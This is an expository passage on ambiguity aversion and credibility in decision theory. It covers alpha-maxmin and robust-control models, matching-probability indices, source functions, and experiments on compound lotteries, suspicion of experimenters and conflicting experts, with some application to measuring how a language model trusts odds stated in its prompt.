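An alpha-maxmin agent with alpha at one half looks Bayesian because it prices each bet at the midpoint of its range. The chance of winning the complementary bet lies between 24% and 44%, so the two midpoints, 66 and 34, add up to 100. Such an agent may perceive a great deal of ambiguity without revealing it in any pair of complementary bets. Bets on three events would reveal it. If the prompt gives red, black and yellow a chance of one third each, again with a credibility of 0.8, the chance of each colour lies between about 27% and 47%, and the agent pays 36.7 for a bet on each. These prices add up to 110, which is impossible for a Bayesian.

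The difference between the two prices indicates credibility, provided that doubt affects both sides equally. It equals the credibility (0.8) times the stated difference (70 − 30), or 32, in every row except the smooth model's, where it is 31.7. At stated odds of 50%, the difference is always zero, whatever the credibility.

These tests assume linear utility and no probability weighting. An agent that fully trusts the 70% but follows the Prelec curve used earlier, with an exponent of 0.62, pays 59 for the original bet and 33 for the complementary one, a total of only 92. Concave utility can also reduce the sum. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a rule for agents that fear their model is only approximately right, which makes the problem especially clear:

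V(f) = min over P of {E_P[u(f)] + θ·R(P‖Q)}.

Q is the model, here the stated odds, and R measures how far P departs from it. A larger θ means more trust in Q. With linear utility, the minimum is −θ·ln E_Q[e^(−x/θ)], where x is the payoff. This is also the certainty equivalent of an agent that trusts Q completely, with the utility function −e^(−x/θ). At θ = 83.5, both agents pay 56 for the original bet and about 20 for the complementary one. No set of prices for gambles with these stated odds can distinguish the agent that distrusts the odds from the one that is averse to risk.

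Matching probabilities can distinguish the two agents if both accept the odds of the comparison gamble. The risk-averse agent, which trusts the stated odds, is indifferent between the original bet and a known 70% chance, while the distrustful agent is indifferent between the bet and a known 56% chance. The complement test should therefore add the matching probabilities for an event and its complement, which sum to 100% for the risk-averse agent whatever its utility or weighting function.

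Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, tries to measure the range of chances an agent considers. The agent chooses among three tickets. The first pays with probability q if an event happens, the second pays with probability 1 − q if it does not, and the third pays with probability q(1 − q) either way. If the event is winning the original bet and q is 34%, a Bayesian that puts the chance of winning at 66% finds all three tickets equally good, each with an overall 22.4% chance of paying. The maxmin agent values the first two tickets at only 19.0% and 15.8%, so it takes the third. It does so whenever 1 − q is between 56% and 76%, so varying q reveals its range exactly.

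For the smooth model, the method finds only part of the range unless ambiguity aversion is strong. Schmidt argues that belief and attitude can't be separated in a similar way for alpha-maxmin and Choquet preferences. The method also requires the agent to trust the device that draws the winning tickets, and a suspicious agent would choose the same tickets as the maxmin agent. In a small laboratory experiment, people perceived almost as much ambiguity about the stock exchange, and about another participant's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, as about Ellsberg's urn.

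### Evidence from portfolio choices

Dembo and colleagues provide the most detailed recent test of these models on individual people. Each of 154 people divided a budget 50 times, at changing prices, among three assets, one with a known one-third chance of paying off and two with unknown chances. People who dislike ambiguity can protect themselves by buying equal amounts of the two unknown assets, because their payoff then does not depend on which of the two is more likely to pay.

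The test does not assume a formula for utility. For each person and each model, Dembo and colleagues calculated a score, which is the largest share of the budget at which the person's choices fit the model. A score of 0.9 means that departures from the model cost the person up to 10% of the budget. In the alpha-maxmin version, the known asset has a weight of one third. The remaining two thirds is divided between the payoffs of the unknown assets, with a share of α going to the lower payoff and 1 − α to the higher.

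| Model | Score above 0.85 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Any consistent rule with equal probabilities | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Better of the previous two for each person | 74.0% | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Any rule that treats the unknown assets alike | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

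The third row includes rank-dependent utility, so it covers people who have definite beliefs and weight them. Alpha-maxmin describes some people much better than expected utility does, but for others it brings no improvement. One subject, who nearly always bought equal amounts of the two unknown assets, scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under alpha-maxmin.

Dembo and colleagues compared these choices with those of 168 people who knew that each asset had a one-third chance of paying out. The two groups' scores for consistency with expected utility were statistically indistinguishable. But under unknown odds, models that allow several possible probability distributions explained many of the remaining departures from expected utility. These models improved the fit less for simulated subjects who made unstructured errors, which suggests that much of the pattern comes from real attitudes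 to ambiguity.

The best value of α was usually just above one half, and for nearly everyone it was below 0.65. Near α = 1, the average score fell to between 0.62 and 0.65. This is strong evidence against people assuming the worst the instructions allow, but it does not rule out maxmin with a narrower range. An α of 0.6 leads to the same choices as a pure worst-case rule in which each unknown asset has a chance between about 27% and 40%.

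The smooth model is untested here because its restrictions depend jointly on utility, φ and μ, and testing it would require assuming particular formulas. It can do no better than the last row of the table.

An AI agent with aversion as mild as α = 0.6 would pay 64 and 32 in the running example. These prices sum to 96, which would be hard to distinguish from 100 unless they were accurate to within a point or two.

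### The dispute over rationality

Researchers still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) reject the view that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to missing information. They argue that people who choose this way will avoid useful information or let irrelevant sunk costs affect their decisions, which most economists would consider absurd.

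Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows how this can happen. A maxmin agent prefers to bet on black-or-yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds, over red-or-yellow. Suppose the agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and may then change its bet. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is at least one third, while the chance of black could be zero, so the agent switches to red. Planning to switch in this case amounts to betting on red-or-yellow from the start, which the agent values at 33, compared with 67 for black-or-yellow. If it foresees the switch and cannot commit to its original bet, it will pay up to 33 to avoid this free information.

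The agent could avoid this by sticking to its original bet. But then a payoff it can no longer receive determines its choice, as a sunk cost might. Once it knows the ball is not yellow, it bets on black if yellow would have paid 100 and on red if yellow would have paid nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with what economists mean by the word. The maxmin set supports their argument, since it may shrink either because the agent has learned something or because the agent has become less cautious.

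Gilboa and Marinacci answer that admitting ignorance is "more rational than to pretend that one knows what cannot be known". An agent that picks an arbitrary probability satisfies the axioms, but it must then base important decisions on a number it cannot justify. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Critics of ambiguity models have the stronger case about consistency over time, and defenders about where the probabilities are supposed to come from.

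In some ambiguous situations, however, the maxmin agent will pay for information rather than avoid it. Suppose it can choose between the bet with stated odds of 70% and a sure 50, and can first check whether the stated odds are true. Without checking, it takes the bet, which it values at 56. If it can check, it takes the bet when the odds are true and the sure 50 when they are false. It values this plan at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66, so it would pay up to 10 to check. The Bayesian with r = ½ would pay nothing, because even if the odds are false it values the bet at 50, the same as the sure amount.

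## Source dependence and how it is measured

In the ambiguity models above, an agent usually has one attitude, such as a single α or φ, that applies wherever the odds are uncertain. But a person may think two events equally likely and still pay more to bet on one of them because of where its uncertainty comes from. Economists use the term "source" for a group of events whose uncertainty comes from the same mechanism or informant. Ellsberg's two urns are different sources, and so are the weather and the stock market. If an agent's attitude depends on the source, a curve measured with one informant's odds may not describe the agent's choices when another informant states the odds.

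### Competence and comparative ignorance

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, proposed that people prefer to bet on subjects they feel they understand, even when the chance of winning is no better. They had 55 students answer 30 multiple-choice questions on topics such as history or sports and rate their confidence in each answer, from 25% (a pure guess among four options) to 100%. The students then chose between betting on their answer and entering a lottery whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. Someone who was 75% sure, for example, could draw from a bag of 100 numbered chips and win with any number up to 75.

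Expected utility predicts indifference between the two bets. Ambiguity aversion predicts a preference for the chips at every level of confidence, because only their odds are exact. The students tended to choose the chips when their confidence was below about 65% and their own answers when it was higher. The 26 students who played for money got 47% of the questions right with an average confidence of 60%, so the chips were on average the better bet, and choosing their own answers probably cost them money.

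The comparison assumes that people act on the confidence they report, but another of Heath and Tversky's experiments doesn't need that assumption. They offered 184 people $5 for correctly guessing whether a randomly selected stock would rise or fall tomorrow, or whether it had risen or fallen yesterday, without looking it up. Although the past is no more ambiguous than the future here, 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow. Heath and Tversky explain this by credit and blame. Yesterday's price is a fact that other people know, so a wrong guess about it feels like ignorance. The contents of Ellsberg's unknown urn and the truth of a doubtful figure in a prompt are also facts that the bettor doesn't know.

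In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky argued that this feeling of ignorance requires a comparison, an idea they called comparative ignorance. In their experiments, people who priced bets on both urns paid less for the one with unknown odds, but the difference largely disappeared when separate groups each priced bets on only one urn. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, restrict comparative ignorance to uncertainty that people regard as knowable. Uncertainty that people see as random can even be attractive, as a hedge against betting on their own ignorance.

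### Source functions

To measure these differences, Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, give each source its own weighting function. For an event E from source S,

W(E) = w_S(P(E)),

where P(E) is the person's own probability for E and w_S is the source function. A person who considers red and black equally likely in both of Ellsberg's urns can then prefer the known urn because its source function is higher at one half. This keeps ordinary probabilities within each source and allows the contradiction only between sources.

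The method requires P(E), which Abdellaoui and colleagues infer from choices. For the temperature in Paris on a future day, they find the temperature at which a person is indifferent between betting on a warmer day and a colder one. Each side then has probability one half for that person. Splitting the halves in the same way gives quarters and eighths, without anyone stating a probability. They also check that events that should be equally likely are interchangeable in bets.

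They summarise each source function by fitting a straight line to it between 0 and 1. Insensitivity is 1 minus the slope, and pessimism is 1 minus the slope minus twice the intercept. Both are zero if weights equal probabilities. The line gives an event with a probability of one half a weight of (1 − pessimism)/2.

In the first experiment, 67 students priced bets of €25 on two urns of eight balls. One urn held a ball of each of eight colours, and the other held an unknown mixture of the same colours. In the second, 62 students priced bets of up to €1,000 on stated chances, the French share index and the temperature in Paris or in a remote country. Half of this group made only hypothetical choices, and in the other half one randomly chosen student played for real. The table shows the results for the urns and for the half with real play.

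| Source | Insensitivity | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with known contents | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| Urn with unknown contents | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Stated chances | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Temperature in Paris | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| French share index | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Temperature in a remote country | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The curves for the two urns differed mainly at high probabilities. A bet on seven of the eight colours had a median weight of 0.94 with the known urn and 0.82 with the unknown one, while a bet on a single colour had a weight of 0.19 with either. Utility was nearly linear for both urns. In the second experiment, pessimism differed significantly between sources but insensitivity did not.

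Some people's attitudes differed much more between sources than these averages suggest. One student, who spent almost two hours on the questions, had a pessimism index of 0.13 for stated chances and 0.55 for the remote temperature. His fitted lines therefore give an even chance a weight of about 0.44 when the chances are stated and 0.23 when they depend on the temperature.

Michael Kilka and Martin Weber reported in 2001 that people betting on share prices were less sensitive to changes in likelihood, and more pessimistic, when the company was less familiar. Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant differences between sources among the students who made hypothetical choices, so the evidence is weaker for imaginary stakes. That is a reason for caution with language models, whose prompts seldom involve real money.

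If researchers plotted the prices of the earlier doubting agent (c = 0.8, r = 0.5) against the stated odds, the agent would appear to have an insensitivity of 0.20 and zero pessimism. This insensitivity equals 1 − c and is nearly the same as the students' figure for the known urn.

### Felt expertise when the odds are stated

Abdellaoui and colleagues follow the usual practice of treating all events with known probabilities as one source. *Ignorance illusion in decisions under risk* (Baars and Goedde-Menke, 2022) tested this practice with 297 students at a German university. The students priced gambles based on a ticket lottery, roulette and craps, a dice game that few Germans know. All three games had the same set of stated chances of winning 100 units, ranging from 1% to 99%. For the 5% chance, students imagined drawing one of 5 winning tickets among 100, winning a roulette bet on two adjacent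 numbers, or throwing an 11 in craps.

Students who felt less expert about a game showed a more pronounced inverse S, even though they had been told the odds. Feeling expert mattered more than being knowledgeable, as students who thought themselves experts but did badly on factual questions distorted the probabilities less than well-informed students who thought themselves laymen. In a second experiment, Baars and Goedde-Menke told people that expertise should not affect such decisions, and the effect of felt expertise disappeared.

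They interpret this as a change in risk attitude, but it could also reflect doubt about the stated odds. Someone who knows craps can check the stated chance against the rules, while a layman has to take it on trust. Rounding does not explain the result, because the first experiment used approximate figures (such as 5.6% for throwing an 11) and the second used exact ones, with similar results. Telling people that expertise is irrelevant may have reassured them that they were missing nothing, as well as correcting a mistake.

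Noise in the price-list answers could also have produced an inverse S. The sure amounts ran from 1 to 40 for chances of 10% or less and from 40 to 99 for chances of 90% or more, so answers that drifted towards the middle of the list would have given that shape. Whatever the cause, the effect of stated odds of 5% differed between games.

### Two indices from three events

Building equally likely events takes many questions and is impractical for most real uncertainties. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, need only three events, exactly one of which will happen. For a share price these could be a clear rise, a clear fall and anything in between. The researcher measures the matching probability of each event and of each pair of events, where a bet on a pair wins if either event happens. If s is the average for the single events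 and t the average for the pairs, the two indices are

b = 1 − t − s and a = 3 × (1/3 − (t − s)).

Index b measures ambiguity aversion. (It is unrelated to the belief b(p) in the credibility formula.) Index a measures ambiguity-generated insensitivity, the tendency to treat different likelihoods as too similar, beyond any such tendency with known odds. With s = 0.25 and t = 0.55, b is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 and a is 3 × (0.333 − 0.30) = 0.10. This agent gives up some chance of winning to avoid ambiguity, but it distinguishes fairly well between one event and two. An agent that treated a pair of events the same as a single event would have a = 1.

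Utility and probability weighting cancel, as in any matching probability. Averaging also cancels the agent's beliefs. The probabilities of the three events add up to 1, so their average is 1/3. Each event belongs to two of the three pairs, so the probabilities of the pairs add up to 2 and average 2/3. An agent that is neutral towards ambiguity therefore has s = 1/3, t = 2/3 and both indices at zero, however likely it thinks each event is.

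The next table shows the cancellation for an agent whose matching probability is always 0.9 times its belief minus 0.05. Each pair is listed in the same position as the single event it leaves out.

| Beliefs in the three events | Matching probabilities, single events | Matching probabilities, pairs | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
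| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.13, 0.04 | 0.22, 0.67, 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The beliefs cancel exactly here because matching probability is linear in belief. If the agent applied Prelec's curve with an exponent of 0.7 to its beliefs, the index a would be 0.27 with equal beliefs and 0.19 with the unequal ones, even though its attitude had not changed. A later paper, *Belief hedges*, extends the method to other sets of events whose unknown beliefs cancel out, and derives improved indices that are valid under all the popular ambiguity theories.

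Researchers often interpret a as the amount of ambiguity a person perceives, but whether that is right depends on the model. A maxmin agent that thinks each event could have any chance from 25% to 45% has s = 0.25 and t = 0.55, which gives the indices from the example, b = 0.20 and a = 0.10. In the earlier example of three colours, a credibility of 0.8 put each chance between about 27% and 47%. That range is just as wide, but a maxmin agent with this range has b = 0.20 and a = 0.20.

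The method also compares an uncertain bet with one whose odds are known in every question. If Fox and Tversky are right about comparative ignorance, this comparison may produce some of the aversion that b measures.

### Trust in another person

Attitudes to ambiguity affect whether people rely on each other. In *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018) had 182 people choose between taking a sure €10 and trusting a partner, who could then split the money equally (€15 each), keep €18 and leave €10, or keep €22 and leave €8. Each of these three options was an event people could bet on. For each event and each pair of events, people chose four times between a bet on the partner's decision and a lottery with known odds. The lottery's odds started at 50% and moved up or down according to their answers.

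The answers also reveal beliefs. The formula that Li and colleagues use to correct for ambiguity attitude simplifies to

P(E) = 1/2 + (m(E) − m(not E)) / (2(1 − a)),

where m(not E) is the matching probability of the other two events together. In the second row of the table above, the first event has m(E) = 0.58 and m(not E) = 0.22, which gives 0.5 + 0.36/1.8 = 0.70, the agent's actual belief.

People with more favourable beliefs about their partners trusted more often, and at the same beliefs, more ambiguity-averse people trusted less often. Insensitivity weakened the link between belief and choice for both optimists and pessimists, so insensitive pessimists trusted more often than other pessimists. The median person was neutral on ambiguity aversion (b) and had an insensitivity (a) of 0.16. 54% of people chose to trust, but only 22% of partners split the money equally.

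A refusal to trust therefore doesn't show that someone thinks badly of the partner. Likewise, an agent that won't act on an informant's odds may consider the informant reliable but dislike depending on a reliability it can't quantify.

### Information, time pressure and error

More information should reduce ambiguity, but one experiment suggests it affects only one of the two components. In *Learning under ambiguity*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) had 64 finance students price options on shares newly listed on the New York Stock Exchange. New shares have no price history, so the researchers could control how much the students knew. The three events were a rise of at least 0.5% on a given day, a fall of at least 0.5%, and a smaller movement.

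These indices came from certainty equivalents and a separate measurement of utility, so they included attitudes to known risk as well as to ambiguity. As the students learned more about a share's past returns, their insensitivity fell but their pessimism did not change. Several earlier studies, including those of Heath and Tversky and of Kilka and Weber, had suggested that pessimism would fall too. Familiarity in those studies meant feeling comfortable with a subject, which a few weeks of anonymous share prices may not provide. The students' beliefs, once corrected for attitude, were close to actual market frequencies, but the students still departed from expected utility when they had the most information.

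Time pressure also affects the two indices differently. Baillon, Huang and colleagues found that it made people more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity. This supports treating the indices as separate components, but it also means that a depends on how carefully people think. Suppose someone is neutral towards ambiguity but answers at random one time in five, with any matching probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then s is 0.37, t is 0.63, a is 0.20 and b is 0.

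Noise is a serious problem outside student samples. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, applied the method to 2,177 Dutch adults in up to six survey waves. The events were based on what a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam share index might be worth after six months.

| Value after six months | Mean matching probability | The other two events together |
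|---|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Below €950 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

These averages give s = 0.43 and t = 0.50, so b is about 0.07 and a is about 0.78. On average, people's matching probabilities were only slightly higher for two events combined than for one. Some people gave an event a lower matching probability than a smaller event contained in it, which no ambiguity model allows. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore estimated the size of each person's errors along with the two attitudes. They sorted people into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One group's choices were too noisy to reveal much about ambiguity attitudes. Insensitivity remained large for most people even after accounting for errors.

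In one wave, the same people also bet on winter temperatures in the Netherlands. A person's ambiguity aversion for the share index was the best predictor of their aversion for the climate, while insensitivity was less consistent across the two. Von Gaudecker and colleagues suggest that aversion is a personal trait and that the amount of perceived ambiguity varies with the source of uncertainty. Abdellaoui and colleagues instead found that pessimism varied between sources rather than insensitivity, but they had only about 30 students with real incentives. It is still unclear how much each component depends on the source.

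### When the agent doubts the yardstick

All matching probabilities are measured against known odds, but a language model may doubt those odds as much as anything else in its prompt. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) shows that matching probabilities exist under fairly weak conditions, but its framework assumes a source of pure risk.

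Let k be the credibility of the yardstick's odds and r the chance of winning if they are false. If the agent finds an event as good as a fully trusted chance v, its measured matching probability m satisfies

k·m + (1 − k)·r = v, so m = (v − (1 − k)·r)/k.

The agent in this example has s = 0.25 and t = 0.55 when it trusts the yardstick. The table shows what a researcher would measure if the agent began to doubt the yardstick without changing its view of the three events.

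| Agent's view of the yardstick | s | t | Aversion b | Insensitivity a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| k = 0.8, even chance if the odds are false | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| k = 0.8, certain loss if the odds are false | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the agent's ambiguity aversion no longer shows up in the measurement. A negative a might be a sign that the agent doubts the yardstick more than the events, but it isn't proof, because some people in ordinary experiments also have negative values.

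The indices measure only how much more ambiguous one source is than the other, so they miss doubt that applies equally to both. Suppose a prompt gives three colours a chance of one third each, and the agent thinks there is a 20% probability that the prompt is false and that any bet it makes would then lose. If it trusts the yardstick, s is 0.27, t is 0.53 and both indices are 0.20. If it has the same doubt about a yardstick described in the same prompt, it matches each colour with a stated 1/3 and each pair with a stated 2/3. Both indices are then zero, and the agent looks neutral even though it distrusts everything it has read.

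Replacing one stated lottery with another doesn't solve this, because the agent may doubt both. Baars and Goedde-Menke's results suggest that even for people, a roulette wheel and an unfamiliar dice game are not interchangeable benchmarks. Using equally likely events, as Abdellaoui and colleagues do, would avoid stated odds, but the agent may find those events ambiguous too. The comparison would then again be relative to a source that may itself be ambiguous.

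The beliefs recovered by Li and colleagues' formula are more robust, because doubt about the yardstick divides both m(E) − m(not E) and 1 − a by k, so the k cancels. For example, if a prompt states chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the agent gives them a credibility of 0.8 and otherwise treats the three events as equally likely, its beliefs are 62.7%, 22.7% and 14.7%. The formula recovers these beliefs even if the agent doubts the yardstick. The highest and lowest beliefs differ by 48 points, compared with 60 in the stated odds, and the ratio 48/60 gives the credibility of 0.8.

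This works only if k and r are the same at every probability on the yardstick. It also can't detect strategic suspicion, because a suspicious agent's matching probabilities are proportional to the stated chances and the formula still returns exactly 70%, 20% and 10%. The suspicion appears only in a and b, the two numbers that are distorted when the agent doubts the yardstick.

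## What experiments with people show about credibility

Experimenters can let people check the odds of a gamble, draw the ball themselves or decide which colour wins. By adding or removing these assurances, they can find out how much of a person's caution comes from distrust.

### Suspicion of the experimenter

Someone betting on a colour that the experimenter picked may wonder why the experimenter picked it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2012), in *Ambiguity Attitudes*, removed this reason for suspicion by letting 272 students in California choose their own colour. Each envelope held 36 slips of paper. A stated number, from 9 to 14, were red, and the rest were green or blue in an unknown mixture. Students could bet $10 on any of the three colours. For someone with no reason to favour green over blue, red is the best bet when there are more than 12 red slips and the worst when there are fewer.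 Charness and colleagues classified students as ambiguity averse if they bet on red with 11 or fewer red slips and kept doing so as the number rose.

Only 8% of the students behaved this way. About 60% were neutral, 12% preferred the unknown colours, and 20% followed no coherent pattern. In a second experiment, 132 other students chose between red and a colour fixed by the experimenters. The fixed colour was blue in one round and green in the next. About 24% looked ambiguity averse in each round, but a student who thinks blue slips are scarce will also avoid blue. The fairer comparison for the 8% is therefore the 19% who showed the aversion in both rounds. By that measure, letting students choose the colour removed more than half of the ambiguity aversion.

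Suspicion may not explain the whole drop. A person who is free to choose between green and blue can decide by tossing a coin, which gives a known chance of winning whatever the mixture. The experiment also paid for one envelope chosen at random, so a student could hedge by betting on green in some envelopes and blue in others. *Randomize at your own Risk* reports that about half of ambiguity-averse subjects treated an experiment with this kind of payment as a single problem, which can make them look neutral. The 8% figure is therefore probably too low.

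The remaining aversion was strong. About three quarters of the averse students still bet on red when only 9 of the 36 slips were red, accepting a known 25% chance when the other two colours averaged 37.5%. The aversion also persisted when students discussed their choices with a partner and then chose again. Nine averse students paired with neutral ones became neutral, but ten neutral students paired with averse ones became averse.

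In most urn experiments, the experimenter also knows more than the participant, and it is usually sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, removed that advantage. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people could bet on heads or tails of a fair coin, or on one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley. Each participant also sent one symbol to the others, and the symbol that most of the others had sent won. In 14 of the 16 sessions, more people bet on the symbols than on the coin. Chen then ran sessions that paid participants for a winning choice and drew from an urn that the other participants had filled. People again leaned towards the symbols.

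Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because participants could guess which symbol other people would send. They tended to bet on the symbol they had sent themselves, so many probably expected others to choose as they did. Someone who thinks the heart has a 60% chance can dislike ambiguity quite a lot and still prefer betting on the heart to betting on a coin flip. Chen accepts that participants may have been slightly averse to ambiguity but chosen the ambiguous bet because they thought its odds were better.

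Other attempts to rule out suspicion have had mixed results. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets filled an urn using a board of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing its purpose. Most people were still ambiguity averse, at about the same rate as with an ordinary urn. Chen suspects this was because the instructions told participants that the board was meant to make the contents unpredictable. Chen also cites an experiment in which fellow participants filled the urn and the aversion disappeared. *The Rich Domain of Ambiguity Explored* finds ambiguity attitudes closer to neutral for natural events than for urns.

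Suspicion therefore seems to explain much of the aversion to Ellsberg's urns, but probably not all of it. It explains the inverse S less well, because strategic suspicion cannot produce that pattern by itself.

### Known reliability as a compound lottery

If an informant's reliability is known, a bet at the odds they state is a compound lottery. The first stage determines whether the informant is right, and the second determines whether the bet wins. Suppose the informant is right four times in five and states a 70% chance of winning 100, and the bet is certain to lose if the informant is wrong. A person reduces this lottery if they multiply the two probabilities and treat the result like any other 56% chance.

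The credibility formula assumes reduction. With linear utility and a Prelec exponent of 0.62, a person who reduces would pay 49 for this bet. Another person with the same beliefs and weighting function may instead value the stages one at a time. They would value the 70% chance at 59, and an 80% chance of something worth 59 at 40. A researcher who assumed reduction would mistake the gap of 9 for extra doubt about the informant.

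In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested whether people reduce compound lotteries to their overall odds, and whether doing so predicts their attitude to ambiguity. He had 142 people in Vancouver choose a colour to bet on for each of four urns and state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these, 104 played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn and 38 for 20 dollars. Each urn held ten balls, and the overall chance of winning was one half for every urn except the second.

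| Contents of the urn | Mean price, $2 prize | Mean price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown mixture | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

In Halevy's sessions with the larger prize, people valued the unknown urn at 1.71 less than the first urn, which held five balls of each colour. They valued the third urn at 1.12 less than the first, although they knew exactly how it would be filled. A discount about two thirds as large as the one for ambiguity can therefore arise when people have no reason to doubt the odds. These sessions used real beads and numbered tokens, and participants could check the contents of the first urn.

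The two attitudes were very closely linked. Of the 23 people who priced the three urns with known odds equally, 22 gave the unknown urn the same price. Of the other 119, only six priced the unknown urn the same as the first. A rule of thumb may explain part of this pattern, since 17 of the 22 priced every urn at exactly half the prize. The association remained when Halevy excluded those 17.

The people who did not reduce compound lotteries fell into two groups of equal size. In one group, prices generally fell or rose steadily as the uncertainty moved from the second stage to the first. The other group priced the all-red-or-all-black urn much like the first urn and priced only the third urn differently, so no single correction for compound lotteries would suit both groups.

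Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a weaker link between reducing compound lotteries to their overall odds and being neutral towards ambiguity. They had 115 students in Paris price bets with a €50 prize. A participant filled the ambiguous urn by drawing two balls, unseen, from a larger bag, so the experimenter didn't know its contents either, and participants chose the winning colour. Four of the 17 students who reduced compound lotteries were ambiguity averse, so multiplying probabilities correctly does not make everyone indifferent to unknown ones. All four were among the 75 advanced engineering students. Of the 30 students who were neutral towards ambiguity, 17 did not reduce compound lotteries.

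In a separate experiment, 94 students priced simple and compound bets with overall chances of one in twelve, one half and eleven in twelve. On average, they priced the compound version €0.36, €1.20 and €2.23 lower, so prices rose less steeply with the chance of winning when the same odds were described in two stages. The effect was modest, and it was clear only among students who saw the compound bets first. When the first stage was a draw of two balls to fill the second urn, the slope of mean prices from the lowest to the highest chance fell from 0.67 to 0.61. A drop in credibility from 1 to about 0.91 would reduce the slope by the same proportion, but the students could see all the balls.

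Training may change the causes of ambiguity aversion. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 actuaries at an international congress with 125 social science students. Participants bet on cards from a deck with known contents, from one of two possible decks whose chances of being used were known or unknown, and from a deck with entirely unknown contents. Both groups were ambiguity averse, but the strong link between ambiguity aversion and attitudes to compound lotteries did not hold across the two groups. Complexity explained part of the students' aversion but none of the actuaries'. The main cause in both groups was a specific dislike of unknown probabilities.

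*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most students and policymakers reduced compound lotteries to their single-stage equivalents when the probabilities were simple enough. Attitudes to compound uncertainty were much more closely linked to attitudes to ambiguity when the extra layer was subjective. *The Rich Domain of Risk* (Armantier and Treich, 2016) reports two experiments in which people behaved differently when bets depended on more complicated events, even though the odds were known. Their attitudes to these bets were closely tied to their attitudes to both ambiguity and compound lotteries. A lower price for a bet after a warning that the odds are "right 80% of the time" could therefore reflect the extra stage of uncertainty as well as the 20% chance that the odds are wrong.

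### Informants of unknown accuracy

Often nobody knows how reliable an informant is. Suppose a bet on red pays 100 and has an even chance of winning, and an informant whose accuracy is somewhere between 50% and 90% reports on the draw. A Bayesian might treat the accuracy as 70%. The bet is then worth 70 after a report of red and 30 after a report of black, which averages 50, its value without the informant. An agent that always assumes the worst uses 50% accuracy after a report of red, which makes the bet worth 50, and 90% after a report of black, which makes it worth 10. For this agent, a report can lower the bet's value but never raise it.

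*Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, by Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy, sets out how behaviour in response to such signals would reveal someone's attitude to uncertainty about what they mean, and examines that behaviour experimentally. Yucheng Liang tested how people respond when a source's accuracy may be either high or low. In theory, they should treat it as a source of medium accuracy. Liang's participants reacted less than that, especially to good news. In terms of the credibility formula, they gave the source a lower c than its average accuracy justified, and an even lower c when the news was good.

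Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva tested a more extreme case. People bet on a draw from an urn with known odds and received a message about the result. A separate draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true. A standard worst-case agent should value the bet less after either message, because each could be false. But ambiguity-averse participants valued the bet the same as before, and ambiguity-seeking ones valued it substantially more. The averse participants may have ignored the message and relied on the odds they already knew. Someone who has only the informant's figure must supply their own odds if they ignore it.

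### Conflicting experts and vague words

Two experts may agree that a chance is between 30% and 70%, or one may put it at 30% and the other at 70%. In three studies published in 1999, Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred experts who agreed on a vague estimate to experts who gave conflicting precise ones. They also rated the conflicting experts as less credible. This makes it harder to explain the preference by attitude alone, since disagreement is evidence that at least one expert is wrong. The preference was clear for good outcomes, but people were nearly evenly split for bad ones.

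In a 2007 survey by Laure Cabantous, 78 French actuaries set higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known, and they charged more when the ambiguity came from conflicting estimates than from imprecise ones. In 2011, she and her colleagues found that American insurers also charged more under ambiguity. These insurers tended to charge more for conflicting estimates than for imprecise ones when covering floods and hurricanes, but less when covering house fires, perhaps because they draw different conclusions about why experts might disagree about each hazard.

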